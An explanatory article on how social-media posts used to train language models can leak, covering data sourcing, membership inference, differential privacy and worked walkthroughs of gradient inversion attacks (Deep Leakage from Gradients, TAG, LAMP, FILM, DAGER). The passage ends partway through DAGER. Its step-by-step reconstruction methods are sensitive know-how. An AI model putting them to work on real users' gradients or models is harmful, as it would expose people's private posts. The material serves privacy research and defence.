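# Privacy risks of social-media text in language models: gradient leakage, model inversion and memorisation of user posts

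## How user posts enter language models and who could get them back

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to follow another. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing, which include social media posts such as Reddit comments, tweets, LinkedIn updates and Facebook posts. Developers also use posts to adapt existing models to narrower jobs, such as flagging abuse. The finished model, and sometimes the by-products of its training, can retain enough of a post for someone else to reconstruct it, or to establish that its author's writing was in the collection. The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) calls such disclosures training data leakage. Few studies of social media address the problem. In *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026)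 found that about 2% of the 203 papers they reviewed address computational privacy risk.

### One post, step by step

Suppose a woman called Mara posts "Second round of chemo at St Anne's on Friday @tomek_b". The post and the probabilities below are invented.

Software first splits the post into tokens, the units of text that a model processes and generates. A common word such as "round" usually stays whole. The handle probably breaks into pieces, such as "@", "tom", "ek" and "_b", because a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries is too small to include every account name. Each vocabulary entry has a number, so the post becomes a list of perhaps fifteen numbers.

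The model holds a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents the token. The model's layers then combine these embeddings, so the numbers at each position also depend on the tokens before it. A whole text can have an embedding too. A search or recommendation service may store one embedding per post and compare embeddings instead of words.

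At every position the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. After "at St Anne's on" it might give "Friday" a probability of 0.02. The loss, the measure of error, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9. Had the model given "Friday" a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.7. For a post of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside it), the average loss is

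$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

An unusually low loss on a post suggests that the model trained on it, but does not prove it, because a common phrase like "good morning everyone" has a low loss under almost any model.

Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the parameters. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, lists how quickly the loss on a given batch of text would rise as each parameter increased. To lower the loss, the training program subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the parameters, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient has one number for each parameter. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has about 124 million parameters, so Mara's fifteen tokens would yield about 124 million numbers. These look like noise to a person,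 but they depend on the post, and somebody who has the model can search for a text that would produce the same numbers. This search is called gradient inversion, and reconstructing training text in this way is called gradient leakage.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats the training cycle over billions or trillions of tokens, so one post is a minute share of the total. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific collection. The developer may have only a few thousand posts and run through them several times, so each post has more influence on the model. To build a classifier, the developer typically replaces the next-token output with a short list of labels, such as "abusive" and "acceptable", and the loss measures the error on the label. Such a classifier cannot write out a post, however well its parameters fit the training examples, so an attacker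 has to work backwards from its outputs or internal values.

In all of this the text sits on the developer's machines. Federated learning leaves it on users' devices. In each round a server sends the current parameters $\theta_r$ to a group of phones, each phone computes something from its own text, and the server combines the results into the next version. In the simplest variant, each phone $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$ on its $n_k$ examples and sends it back, and the server takes a single step with the weighted average:

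$$\theta_{r+1} = \theta_r - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k.$$

Sending so many numbers after every training step is slow. In federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed in the 2010s, the phone instead takes several steps on its own and sends only the total change in the model's parameters.

Text is harder to recover when the phone takes several local training steps before replying. After a single step, the server has the exact parameters the phone used, so it can test a guess by computing the gradient of the guessed post and comparing it with the phone's. After several steps, it has only the starting and final parameters, not the intermediate ones at which the phone computed its later gradients. The attacker therefore has to simulate the whole local run, usually without knowing how the phone divided its posts into batches. Much of the literature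 assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and studies everything it receives. A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out so that the phone's reply reveals more.

### Where developers use posts

Some open pretraining collections list their sources. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes Reddit posts and comments, and Meta trained its 2022 OPT models partly on an archive of Reddit threads. Outsiders have to rely on company announcements to learn what the leading commercial models were trained on.

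In April 2025, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train its generative models on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, and on questions people ask its assistant, Meta AI. Meta had trained the models this way in other regions since their launch. It excludes private messages, but in March 2026 it clarified on the same page that it may train on a message if anyone in the chat shares it with an AI feature. EU users can file an objection. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, found no such option in her settings from the United States. It appeared when she routed her connection through London, but the form returned an error.

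LinkedIn also made training the default. Out-Law News reported that LinkedIn had announced it would use public posts, comments and profile data, including names and photos, to improve generative AI from 3 November 2025, and that the Dutch data protection authority had urged users to switch the setting off. According to TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to start to train its AI on member profiles*, opting out affects only data collected afterwards, and earlier data stays in the training environment.

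Reddit sells access to its users' posts. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that posts are an important means of training language models and that it would continue to license them for this use, according to 404 Media's *Reddit: 'We Are in the Early Stages of Monetizing Our User Base'*. Reddit (2026) reported in its annual accounts that it had 143.7 million dollars of revenue still to come from contracts longer than a year, mainly from content licensing, and expected 118.9 million of it in 2026. The company is closing the older, open route to posts, its legacy public data interface, in March 2027, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). This does not affect copies already in collections such as Dolma.

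Smaller models use posts too. Goswami and colleagues list sentiment analysis, emotion detection and offensive language identification among the common tasks, and two of the datasets in their experiments, Sentiment140 and OLID, consist of tweets. Posts may also enter training through chatbots. Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, which could include a post that somebody pastes into a chat to ask for advice. Phone keyboards also learn to suggest the next word from what people type. Google has used federated learning for this in its Gboard keyboard, where the text includes messages that people never meant to publish.

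### What sets posts apart as training data

Posts are short, which makes gradient inversion easier because the attacker has to recover fifteen tokens instead of five hundred. But it also makes it harder to tell whether a post was in the training data, since there are few tokens on which the model's behaviour could differ from chance.

User posts are full of names, handles, places and dates. These strings are rare in the language as a whole, and a model can predict "@tomek_b" with confidence only if it has seen that handle before. But people copy, quote and repost, so a string that is rare in English may occur hundreds of times in one collection. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) list rare sequences, duplicated examples, larger models and longer prompts among the conditions that raise measured memorisation. A widely shared post containing a phone number meets the first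 two conditions.

One account may contain thousands of posts. Even if no single post identifies Mara, her spelling habits, slang and recurring subjects may identify her across many posts. Removing names is a weak remedy because, as Goswami and colleagues point out, stylistic markers and phonetic spellings remain. They judged that anonymised text could still be traced through style and syntax in 55% of cases in the work they reviewed on recognising a writer's native language or dialect. Having many posts from one account also means that an attacker who holds a few of Mara's posts can test whether a model was trained on any of her writing, without having the particular posts that the developer used.

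Finally, when a user deletes a post, the platform can remove the original within seconds, but reposts and the copy in a training collection may survive. The model has no entry for the post that an engineer could look up and erase. KC and colleagues describe this mismatch as one reason the legal right to erasure is hard to apply to model parameters.

### Why a public post can still be a private matter

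While Mara's public post remains online under her name, a model that repeats it arguably does no more harm than a search engine would. That argument no longer holds once she deletes the post or locks her account, and it never applied to keyboard input or to messages that a friend forwarded to an assistant.

It also does not cover cases where the sensitive fact is that a person's data is in the collection at all. In an example from KC and colleagues, anyone who learns that a record helped train a hospital's model also learns that the person was a patient there. The same inference would work on a classifier trained on posts from an eating disorder support forum, even if the attacker recovered none of their text.

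The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, on which KC and colleagues build, provides a more general argument. Under this theory, a flow of information is a violation when it breaks the norms of its setting, which cover the people involved, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. Mara told friends and followers about her treatment so that they would wish her luck. If an insurer's software later draws on the diagnosis, the recipient and the terms have both changed, even though the insurer could have read the post at any time. KC and colleagues' own insurance example involves a chatbot's memory of what a user said in confidence. Applying it to public posts is an analogy, and the case is weaker because someone who posts publicly has accepted some unknown readers. It is harder to argue that she has accepted permanent storage in a form she cannot inspect.

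Europe's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not that information is public. To decide whether a model counts as anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers how likely someone is to extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries, so the success rates of attacks matter legally as well as technically.

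### What an attacker needs

Those rates depend heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can send queries and study the outputs, from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters. Their black-box attacker can send unlimited queries, but a commercial service may cap the number of queries and hide the probabilities behind its answers, which prevents ordinary users from carrying out many published attacks. The table lists what else an attacker might have.

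| What the attacker holds | What the attacker seeks | Name of the attack | What can come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients or parameter changes from a user's device, plus the model | The text on the device | Gradient inversion | Loose tokens, fragments or whole posts |
| The weights of a finished classifier | Posts from its training data | Model inversion | Text that resembles a class of posts, occasionally an original |
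| Stored vectors, plus access to the model that made them | The text behind each vector | Embedding inversion | A paraphrase, a partial copy or the exact text |
| Query access to a text generator | Posts or personal details that the model memorised | Extraction | Word-for-word stretches, mixed with invented text |
| Two versions of a model, before and after an update | Text that the developer added or removed in between | Model comparison | Phrases specific to the change |
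| A candidate post, plus the model's probabilities for it | Whether that post was in the training data | Membership inference | A score, then a yes or no |
| Several texts by one person, plus the model's probabilities for them | Whether any text by that person was in the training data | User inference | A score, then a yes or no |

The people who can see gradients are usually the operator of the federated server or someone who has broken into it. Anyone can get the weights when a developer publishes the model. Stored vectors tend to leak the way databases do, through theft or careless sharing, and their owners may guard them less closely than the posts because the vectors look meaningless.

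### How researchers score the attacks

Membership inference and user inference attacks compute a score and answer yes if it exceeds a threshold the attacker chooses. The true-positive rate is the share of training posts that get a yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of other posts that do. AUROC summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random training post scores higher than a random post from outside the training data, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

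An average of this kind can hide the cases that matter most. An attack that recognises one training post in ten with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUROC of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, which looks close to useless. Another attack could also reach 55% by scoring all training posts very slightly higher than outside posts. If the threshold is strict enough that only one outside post in a thousand is wrongly flagged, the first attack still catches about 10% of the training posts. The second catches fewer than 0.2%, if its scores for training and outside posts follow bell curves of equal width. Many researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, alongside the AUROC.

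False alarms matter even more when few of the candidate posts were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 99 posts. Even if it also found all 100 real ones, about half of the posts it flagged would be false alarms.

Reconstruction needs other measures. ROUGE measures the overlap between the recovered text and the original. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. For the nine words of Mara's post without the handle, a scrambled recovery, "Friday round of second chemo on at St Anne's", has every word right and scores 100% on ROUGE-1, 38% on ROUGE-2 and 67% on ROUGE-L. The fluent but false "Second round of chemo at St Mary's on Monday" scores 78%, 63% and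 78%, which is higher on two of the three measures despite the wrong hospital and day. A high ROUGE score thus shows resemblance, but one still has to check whether the name or the number was recovered. Exact-match recovery, a stricter and simpler measure, is the share of texts that the attack recovers without a single error. A post with one wrong comma counts as a failure, even if the diagnosis is there.

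All these measures require someone who knows the right answer. Researchers therefore often plant canaries, which are artificial texts such as an invented phone number, in the training data. They then test how strongly the model favours these texts or whether an attack recovers them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person can change a trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance, let $D$ and $D'$ be neighbouring datasets, identical except for one record, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. In the standard definition, which Klymenko and colleagues set out for text, the procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if always $\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$. A smaller budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection: at 0 the record has no influence, at 1 it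 can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7, and at 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. The usual training method, DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2016, computes the gradient of each example separately and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to that length. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and updates the model with the noisy result. Clipping limits how much Mara's post can contribute to a step, and the noise obscures whether it contributed. The method tracks the budget over all steps, and its guarantee adds a small allowance, $\delta$, to the right-hand side of the inequality. An attacker may still infer something about Mara, but according to Klymenko and colleagues she gains plausible deniability, because the attacker cannot be sure that a recovered keyword was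 really hers. How much deniability she gains depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one post and Mara wrote 500, a budget of 1 per post guarantees only a budget of 500 for Mara herself, which is practically no protection. To protect the person, a developer has to clip the joint contribution of everything she wrote.

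## Reconstructing text by matching gradients

Federated learning protects a post only if nobody can reconstruct its text from the gradient. An attacker often can when the gradient comes from a single short text, because the gradient is partly made of copies of its input.

### How a gradient carries its input

Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply a row of numbers by a table of weights. Take a very small one, with input $x = (2, -1)$, a weight table $W$ of two rows and two columns, and output $y = xW$. During training the program works backwards from the loss and computes an error signal $\delta$ for the layer, which states how quickly the loss would rise if each output number rose. Suppose $\delta = (0.5, 0.1)$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ affects the loss only by multiplying $x_i$ and adding the product to $y_j$, so its gradient is $x_i\delta_j$.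 For the whole table this gives

$$\nabla_W L = x^{\top}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.2 \\ -0.5 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is 0.5 times $x$ and the second is 0.1 times $x$. Someone who has only this table can tell that the first input number was −2 times the second, but can't work out the overall scale of $x$. Many layers also add an adjustable number, a bias, to each output. The gradient of the biases is $\delta$, so dividing a column by the matching entry of $\delta$ gives $x$ exactly.

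The picture blurs when the phone combines several texts in one batch. Let a second input, $(1, 3)$ with error signal $(-0.2, 0.4)$, join the first. The two gradients add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -1.1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and neither column is a multiple of either input. Any two inputs that point in different directions could have produced this table, given suitable error signals. Real layers are hundreds or thousands of numbers wide, so they can hold many more inputs before this happens, which is what the later attacks DAGER and TIGER exploit. The attacks in this section take another route: they use the rest of the network, which determines the error signal that each input would produce.

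### Which words occurred

The embedding table works like a linear layer with an unusual input. Looking up a token is the same as multiplying the table by a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's number. By the rule above, only the rows that meet a 1 can have a non-zero gradient. If $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $e_i$ its embedding, the gradient for row $v$ of the table $E$ is

$$\nabla_{E_v} L = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}.$$

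When token $v$ does not occur, the sum is empty and the row is zero. For Mara's post, a table of 50,000 rows would have about fifteen non-zero rows, including those for "chemo", "Anne", "tom", "ek" and "_b". The attacker therefore knows which tokens the post contains before any search begins, but not their order or how often each occurs. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, call this kind of leak "shallow" because the original sentence remains ambiguous. If a post is about an illness, the list of tokens may be enough to reveal it.

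All this assumes that the model has separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. GPT-2, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B use one table for both. At the output, training raises the probability of the right token and lowers that of every other, so nearly every row of a shared table has a non-zero gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, tested both designs on sentences from film reviews. With separate tables, they found 866 of 921 distinct tokens and no false ones. With GPT-2's shared table, they needed an extra calculation to separate the input and output contributions. They found 875 of 906 tokens, but only 21% of the tokens on their list had occurred in the text. They point out that shared tables are standard in small models that run on devices. The word list therefore has the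 most false entries in the models that phones are most likely to train.

### Gradient matching step by step

Zhu and colleagues went on from words to whole texts. Their attacker has the model's parameters $\theta$ and the gradient $g$ that one participant sent, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy input with random numbers, one embedding for each position, and do the same for a dummy label.
2. Run the model on the dummy and compute its gradient, exactly as the phone did with the real text.
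3. Measure the squared distance between the dummy gradient and $g$.
4. Work out how this distance changes with each number in the dummy, and move the dummy a little in the direction that shrinks it. The model's parameters stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then replace each dummy embedding with the token whose row in the embedding table lies nearest.

Written as one objective, the attacker looks for

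$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \nabla_\theta L(x', y'; \theta) - g \right\rVert^2 .$$

In the two-number layer, suppose the attacker knows $\delta$ and starts from the guess $(1, 1)$. The squared distance between the gradients is 1.30. One step of size 1 moves the guess to $(1.52, -0.04)$ and cuts the distance to 0.30, and further steps lead to $(2, -1)$. The search is harder in a real network because the error signal changes along with the dummy. The distance therefore has many low points, and the search can settle in one that belongs to a different text. Step 4 also takes the derivative of a gradient, so the model must be smooth enough to differentiate twice.

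Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on text using BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. They gave it random rather than trained parameters and used three sentences from a machine-learning conference's website. After 30 iterations, the attack had turned random tokens into nearly complete sentences, with a few errors that they attributed to ambiguous tokenisation. They published no average score for text, and their limit of eight examples per batch comes from images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

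Three sentences prove that the attack can work but are too few to show how often it does, and later tests were much less favourable. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, ran it on GPT-2 with one Wikipedia sentence per batch, and the average ROUGE-1 was 3%. When they varied the starting point of the search for one sentence, it recovered the original only from a start that differed by a word or two. The attack did better on BERT classifiers. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, tested it on short example sentences from linguistics texts and measured a ROUGE-1 of 59% but a ROUGE-2 of only 8%, which means it found many of the words but almost none of their order.

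### Why text is harder than images

Each colour channel of a pixel has 256 possible values, whereas each position in a text has 30,522 possible tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Small errors also do more damage in text. A photograph in which every pixel is slightly off still shows the face, but an embedding that is slightly off may be closest to an unrelated token. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) add in *TAG* that the sensitive part of a text is often a few particular tokens, such as a name, a time or a place, and that the attacker needs to recover those exact tokens.

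Word order is also hard to recover. Balunović and colleagues point out that "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can produce similar gradients, so the gradient distance barely distinguishes them. Descent also changes the dummy input in small steps. To swap two words, it would have to pass through mixtures of both, which may match the gradient worse than either order.

Deng and colleagues worked on the distance. When a model has already had some training, most entries of its gradient are close to zero and a few are large. Suppose a dummy gradient is wrong by 1 in one entry and by 0.01 in a hundred others. In the squared distance, the hundred small errors together count for 1% as much as the large one. If the attacker adds up absolute differences instead, they count for just as much. TAG combines both kinds:

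$$D = \lVert g' - g \rVert_2 + \alpha \lVert g' - g \rVert_1 ,$$

where $g'$ is the dummy gradient and $\alpha$ is larger for the layers nearest the input, because their gradients depend most directly on the tokens.

The test data were sentences from linguistics books and articles (CoLA), film reviews (SST-2), and news and Wikipedia text (RTE). On 100 random sentences, TAG's ROUGE-2 score was about 2.7 times as high as the original attack's, and its other scores were about 1.5 times as high. Its scores were still low in absolute terms. Across the three collections, it recovered 29% of tokens from the smallest of four BERT-type models, with a ROUGE-2 of 3%, and 50% from the largest, with a ROUGE-2 of 15%. The 88.9% in Deng and colleagues' abstract is a maximum, from a single sentence in which TAG recovered eight of nine tokens.

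They also found that more text leaked with a smaller vocabulary. Recovery rose from 34% to 55% of tokens when they replaced BERT's vocabulary with one of 21,128 entries. But the smaller vocabulary came from a Chinese version of BERT, so it probably also split the English sentences differently, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. An effect of size is still plausible because the attacker has to guess the labels together with the text, and in next-word prediction the labels are themselves tokens. According to *Decepticons* (2022), this uncertainty about the labels makes TAG weaker as the vocabulary grows.

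### Using a language model to restore the order

LAMP, the attack by Balunović and colleagues, interrupts the descent at intervals to rearrange the words. It begins with 500 random dummies and keeps the one whose gradient matches best. It then takes 75 descent steps, with a penalty that stops the dummy embeddings from growing far longer than real ones. After these steps, it tries 200 rearrangements, each of which swaps two tokens, moves one token or a run of tokens, or shifts the beginning of the text to the end. For each candidate, it adds the gradient mismatch to a weighted GPT-2 score for how unlikely the sentence is as English. It keeps the candidate with the lowest total and resumes the descent. GRAB, a later attack aimed at realistic federated training, also alternates between descent and rearrangement.

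In one test, the original text was "a well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship". TAG returned "the friendship taken and lovely a made often depiction of well mysteries". LAMP returned "a well often made - and lovely depiction mysteries of mysteries of friendship", which is still wrong but much closer to the original.

Without GPT-2's score, the attack's ROUGE-1 on CoLA fell only from 90% to 87%, while its ROUGE-2 fell from 52% to 27%. The attack therefore gets most of the words from the gradient but relies on the language model for much of their order. Leaving all the rearranging until the end of the search lowered the scores similarly.

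LAMP recovered more text from a small model than from a larger one, contrary to Deng and colleagues' finding that small models leaked less. Its ROUGE-2 was 59% on a compressed six-layer BERT and 52% on the standard twelve-layer one. Small models had seemed safer because the earlier attack was weak. Models that had already gone through two passes of fine-tuning also seemed safer under a weaker attack. TAG's ROUGE-2 on CoLA dropped to 3% for these models, while LAMP's was still 46%.

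Balunović and colleagues obtained these scores by assuming that the attacker knows each text's label and length, both of which make the attack easier. They argue that an attacker without this information could try every possibility, which is reasonable for one text with two possible labels but becomes laborious as the number of texts and labels grows.

### Building sentences from the leaked words

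Gupta and colleagues largely gave up matching. Their attack, FILM, starts from the word list in the embedding gradient and lets the model under attack write a sentence with it. The method is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising sentence openings, extends each by every permitted word, and retains the best of the results. FILM permits only words from the list, begins with capitalised ones, and penalises repeated word pairs, because the list does not say how often a word occurred. A last stage shuffles phrases and single tokens to correct slips such as "The mouse chases the cat" for "The cat chases the mouse". It looks for the version $x$ with the lowest

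$$S(x) = \exp\big(L(x)\big) + \beta \,\lVert \nabla_\theta L(x) \rVert ,$$

where $L(x)$ is the average loss on the sentence, $\nabla_\theta L(x)$ is the sentence's own gradient and $\beta$ is a weight. Both terms tend to be small for sentences on which the model has trained.

This score does not compare the candidate with the gradient that the phone sent. After the first stage, FILM relies on the model already assigning high probability to certain text, including text it has memorised. That explains why the attack grows stronger as training proceeds. With one Wikipedia sentence per batch, average ROUGE-L rose from 41% before fine-tuning to 53% later. Attacks on images grow weaker as training proceeds. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, explain that a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes them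 harder to tell apart.

FILM's reliance on likely text also explains its typical mistakes. When the original sentence described a man who died in a plane crash on 29 March 1959 on his way to Bangui, FILM's version had him dying in a plane crash on 6 April 2015 on his way to Guadalcanal. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) re-tested FILM with planted canaries and found the same weakness. The recovered sentences closely resembled the training data, but none contained the sensitive parts. When Shrikanth and colleagues ran FILM on models that had not yet trained on the private text, it recovered no sentence exactly.

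The first stage, recovering the word list, also has a weak point. Gupta and colleagues reported a perfect word list from GPT-2, but GPT-2 normally uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the result seems to assume an attacker who can see the input side of that table's gradient separately. A developer can also prevent this recovery by freezing the embedding table during fine-tuning, though Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* that later attacks do not need the list.

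### What happens as batches grow

When a phone averages the gradients of four posts, the attacker must recover four unknown texts from one set of numbers. The average is also the same for all 24 possible orders of the posts, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this pulled the search in conflicting directions. For images, they solved this by updating one dummy image at a time. For text, Balunović and colleagues measured how reconstruction quality on BERT falls as more texts are averaged. The table gives ROUGE-2 in per cent, using the better of LAMP's two variants in each case. Rotten Tomatoes is a second collection of film reviews, with longer sentences, typically of 14 to 27 words.

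| Text | Attack | 1 text per batch | 2 texts | 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Deep Leakage from Gradients | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| CoLA | TAG | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| CoLA | LAMP | 52 | 31 | 22 |
| SST-2 | Deep Leakage from Gradients | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| SST-2 | TAG | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| SST-2 | LAMP | 57 | 46 | 33 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Deep Leakage from Gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TAG | 4 | 3 | 1 |
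| Rotten Tomatoes | LAMP | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Reconstruction is even harder when texts are long and batches are large. With four of the longer reviews in a batch, LAMP recovered about one word pair in 25, too few to make the text readable.

FILM was the first of these attacks to produce readable sentences from large batches, with up to 128 sentences from Wikipedia or the emails of the energy company Enron. With one sentence per batch, ROUGE-2 averaged 44% for Wikipedia and 45% for Enron. Gupta and colleagues describe recovery at this batch size as near-perfect, but that is true only of the best of their 20 test batches. Average ROUGE-2 fell to 16% and 20% at 16 sentences per batch, and to 14% and 19% at 128. ROUGE-1 levelled off at about 37% in both collections, probably in part because almost any English sentence shares words like "the" and "of" with the original.

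Gupta and colleagues also measured the share of names, places, dates and similar details that their attack recovered without error. For Wikipedia, the average was about a quarter at every batch size except 64, where it was 36%. For Enron at 16 sentences per batch, they report two different averages, 40% and 69%, so the risk to names in email remains uncertain.

These scores describe only one sentence from the batch. To recover more, Gupta and colleagues repeated the search 100 times on a batch of 16 sentences, discouraging phrases it had already produced. This recovered partial versions of about a third of the sentences, using a lenient threshold of ROUGE-L above 25%. Only 7% of the 100 outputs met that threshold, and an attacker without the original sentences would have no sure way to identify them.

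Theory supports the trend towards larger errors with larger batches. Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error of gradient matching for images, which grows with the square root of the batch size. The proof assumes that the distance being minimised has a single minimum, which is rarely true of deep networks, so the bound cannot predict the size of the error for text. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) judged in *SoK*, a survey of gradient inversion, that the threat to language models was limited so far. That judgement is fair for the four attacks described here, but much less so for DAGER, which recovers far larger batches almost exactly.

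### How far the results carry over to posts

Neither the original experiments with the four attacks nor the re-tests by Shrikanth and colleagues used social-media text. The Enron emails, which people wrote to one another without an editor, come closest, but applying any of the scores to posts is still reasoning by analogy.

Deng and colleagues recovered 34% of tokens from sentences of up to ten words but only 23% from sentences of more than fifty, which suggests that short posts are easier to reconstruct than longer texts. Mara's post, with fifteen tokens, should therefore be among the easier ones, provided that her phone sends the gradient of that post alone.

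The style of posts probably makes them harder to reconstruct with LAMP and FILM, which both favour text to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability. Gupta and colleagues kept only sentences on which GPT-2 was fairly accurate, with an average loss below about 3.9, so their test data would have excluded many posts full of slang, misspellings and handles. A search guided by GPT-2 is unlikely to put "tom", "ek" and "_b" next to each other, and likely to replace an odd spelling with a usual one if the word list allows it. The leak through the embedding rows does not depend on style. If the model has separate tables, the attacker's list includes "chemo" and the pieces of the handle, however unlikely the post is as English.

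## Exact recovery from the structure of transformer gradients

Gradient matching searches for a whole text at once, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{70}$ possible texts of fifteen tokens. The strongest attacks instead test one token at a time, which is possible because the gradient of an attention layer reveals a small region that contains all the layer's inputs.

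### Where the inputs must lie

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which tokens influence one another through attention. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to determine how much of their values to mix in. The attacks use the gradient of the query table, $W_Q$.

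Suppose a batch contains $T$ tokens in total and each token's vector has $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden size. Stack the vectors $z_1,\dots,z_T$ as the rows of a table $Z$, so that the queries are $Q = ZW_Q$. Let $D = \partial L/\partial Q$ hold the error signals, one row per token. As in any linear layer, each token contributes its input multiplied by its error signal, and the contributions add up:

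$$G = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top} D .$$

Column $j$ of $G$ is therefore $\sum_t D_{tj}\,z_t$, a weighted sum of the input vectors. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but whatever they are, every column lies in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. The span of $T$ vectors has at most $T$ dimensions, so the rank of $G$, the number of dimensions its columns span, is also at most $T$.

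To test tokens, the attacker needs the converse to hold, so that every input lies in the span of the columns. Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues prove in *DAGER* (2024) that it does if $T$ is smaller than $d$ and the rows of $D$ are independent, meaning no token's error signal is a weighted sum of the others. The usual exception is the last token of a text in next-word training. Nothing follows it, so the model makes no scored prediction there, its row of $D$ is zero, and its vector drops out of the gradient.

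### An example in three dimensions

Let $d = 3$, and let the batch contain two tokens with vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and error signals $(2,0,1)$ and $(1,-1,0)$. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 3 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In every column, the third number is the sum of the first two. The columns therefore span the plane $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$, which an attacker can find from $G$ alone. A candidate's distance from the plane is $|x_1 + x_2 - x_3|/\sqrt{3}$. This is zero for both true tokens and 1.15 for a third vocabulary entry, $(1,1,0)$, so the attacker rejects the third.

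A wrong token would pass if its vector lay in the plane, as $(1,1,2)$ does. A vector drawn at random from the whole space has zero probability of lying in it. Real embeddings are not random and computers round their results, so the attacker accepts any candidate whose distance from the plane is below a small threshold.

Now suppose that $(1,1,0)$ is also in the batch. The three vectors are linearly independent, so every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them. Every candidate is then at distance zero, so the test rejects none of them.

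### Testing tokens, then sentences

DAGER, the attack by Petrov and colleagues, applies this test at the first two attention layers. In GPT-2 and BERT, the vector that enters the first layer combines a token's embedding with a position embedding, so DAGER tests every vocabulary entry at every position. If Mara's post is in the batch, "chemo" passes the test at position 4.

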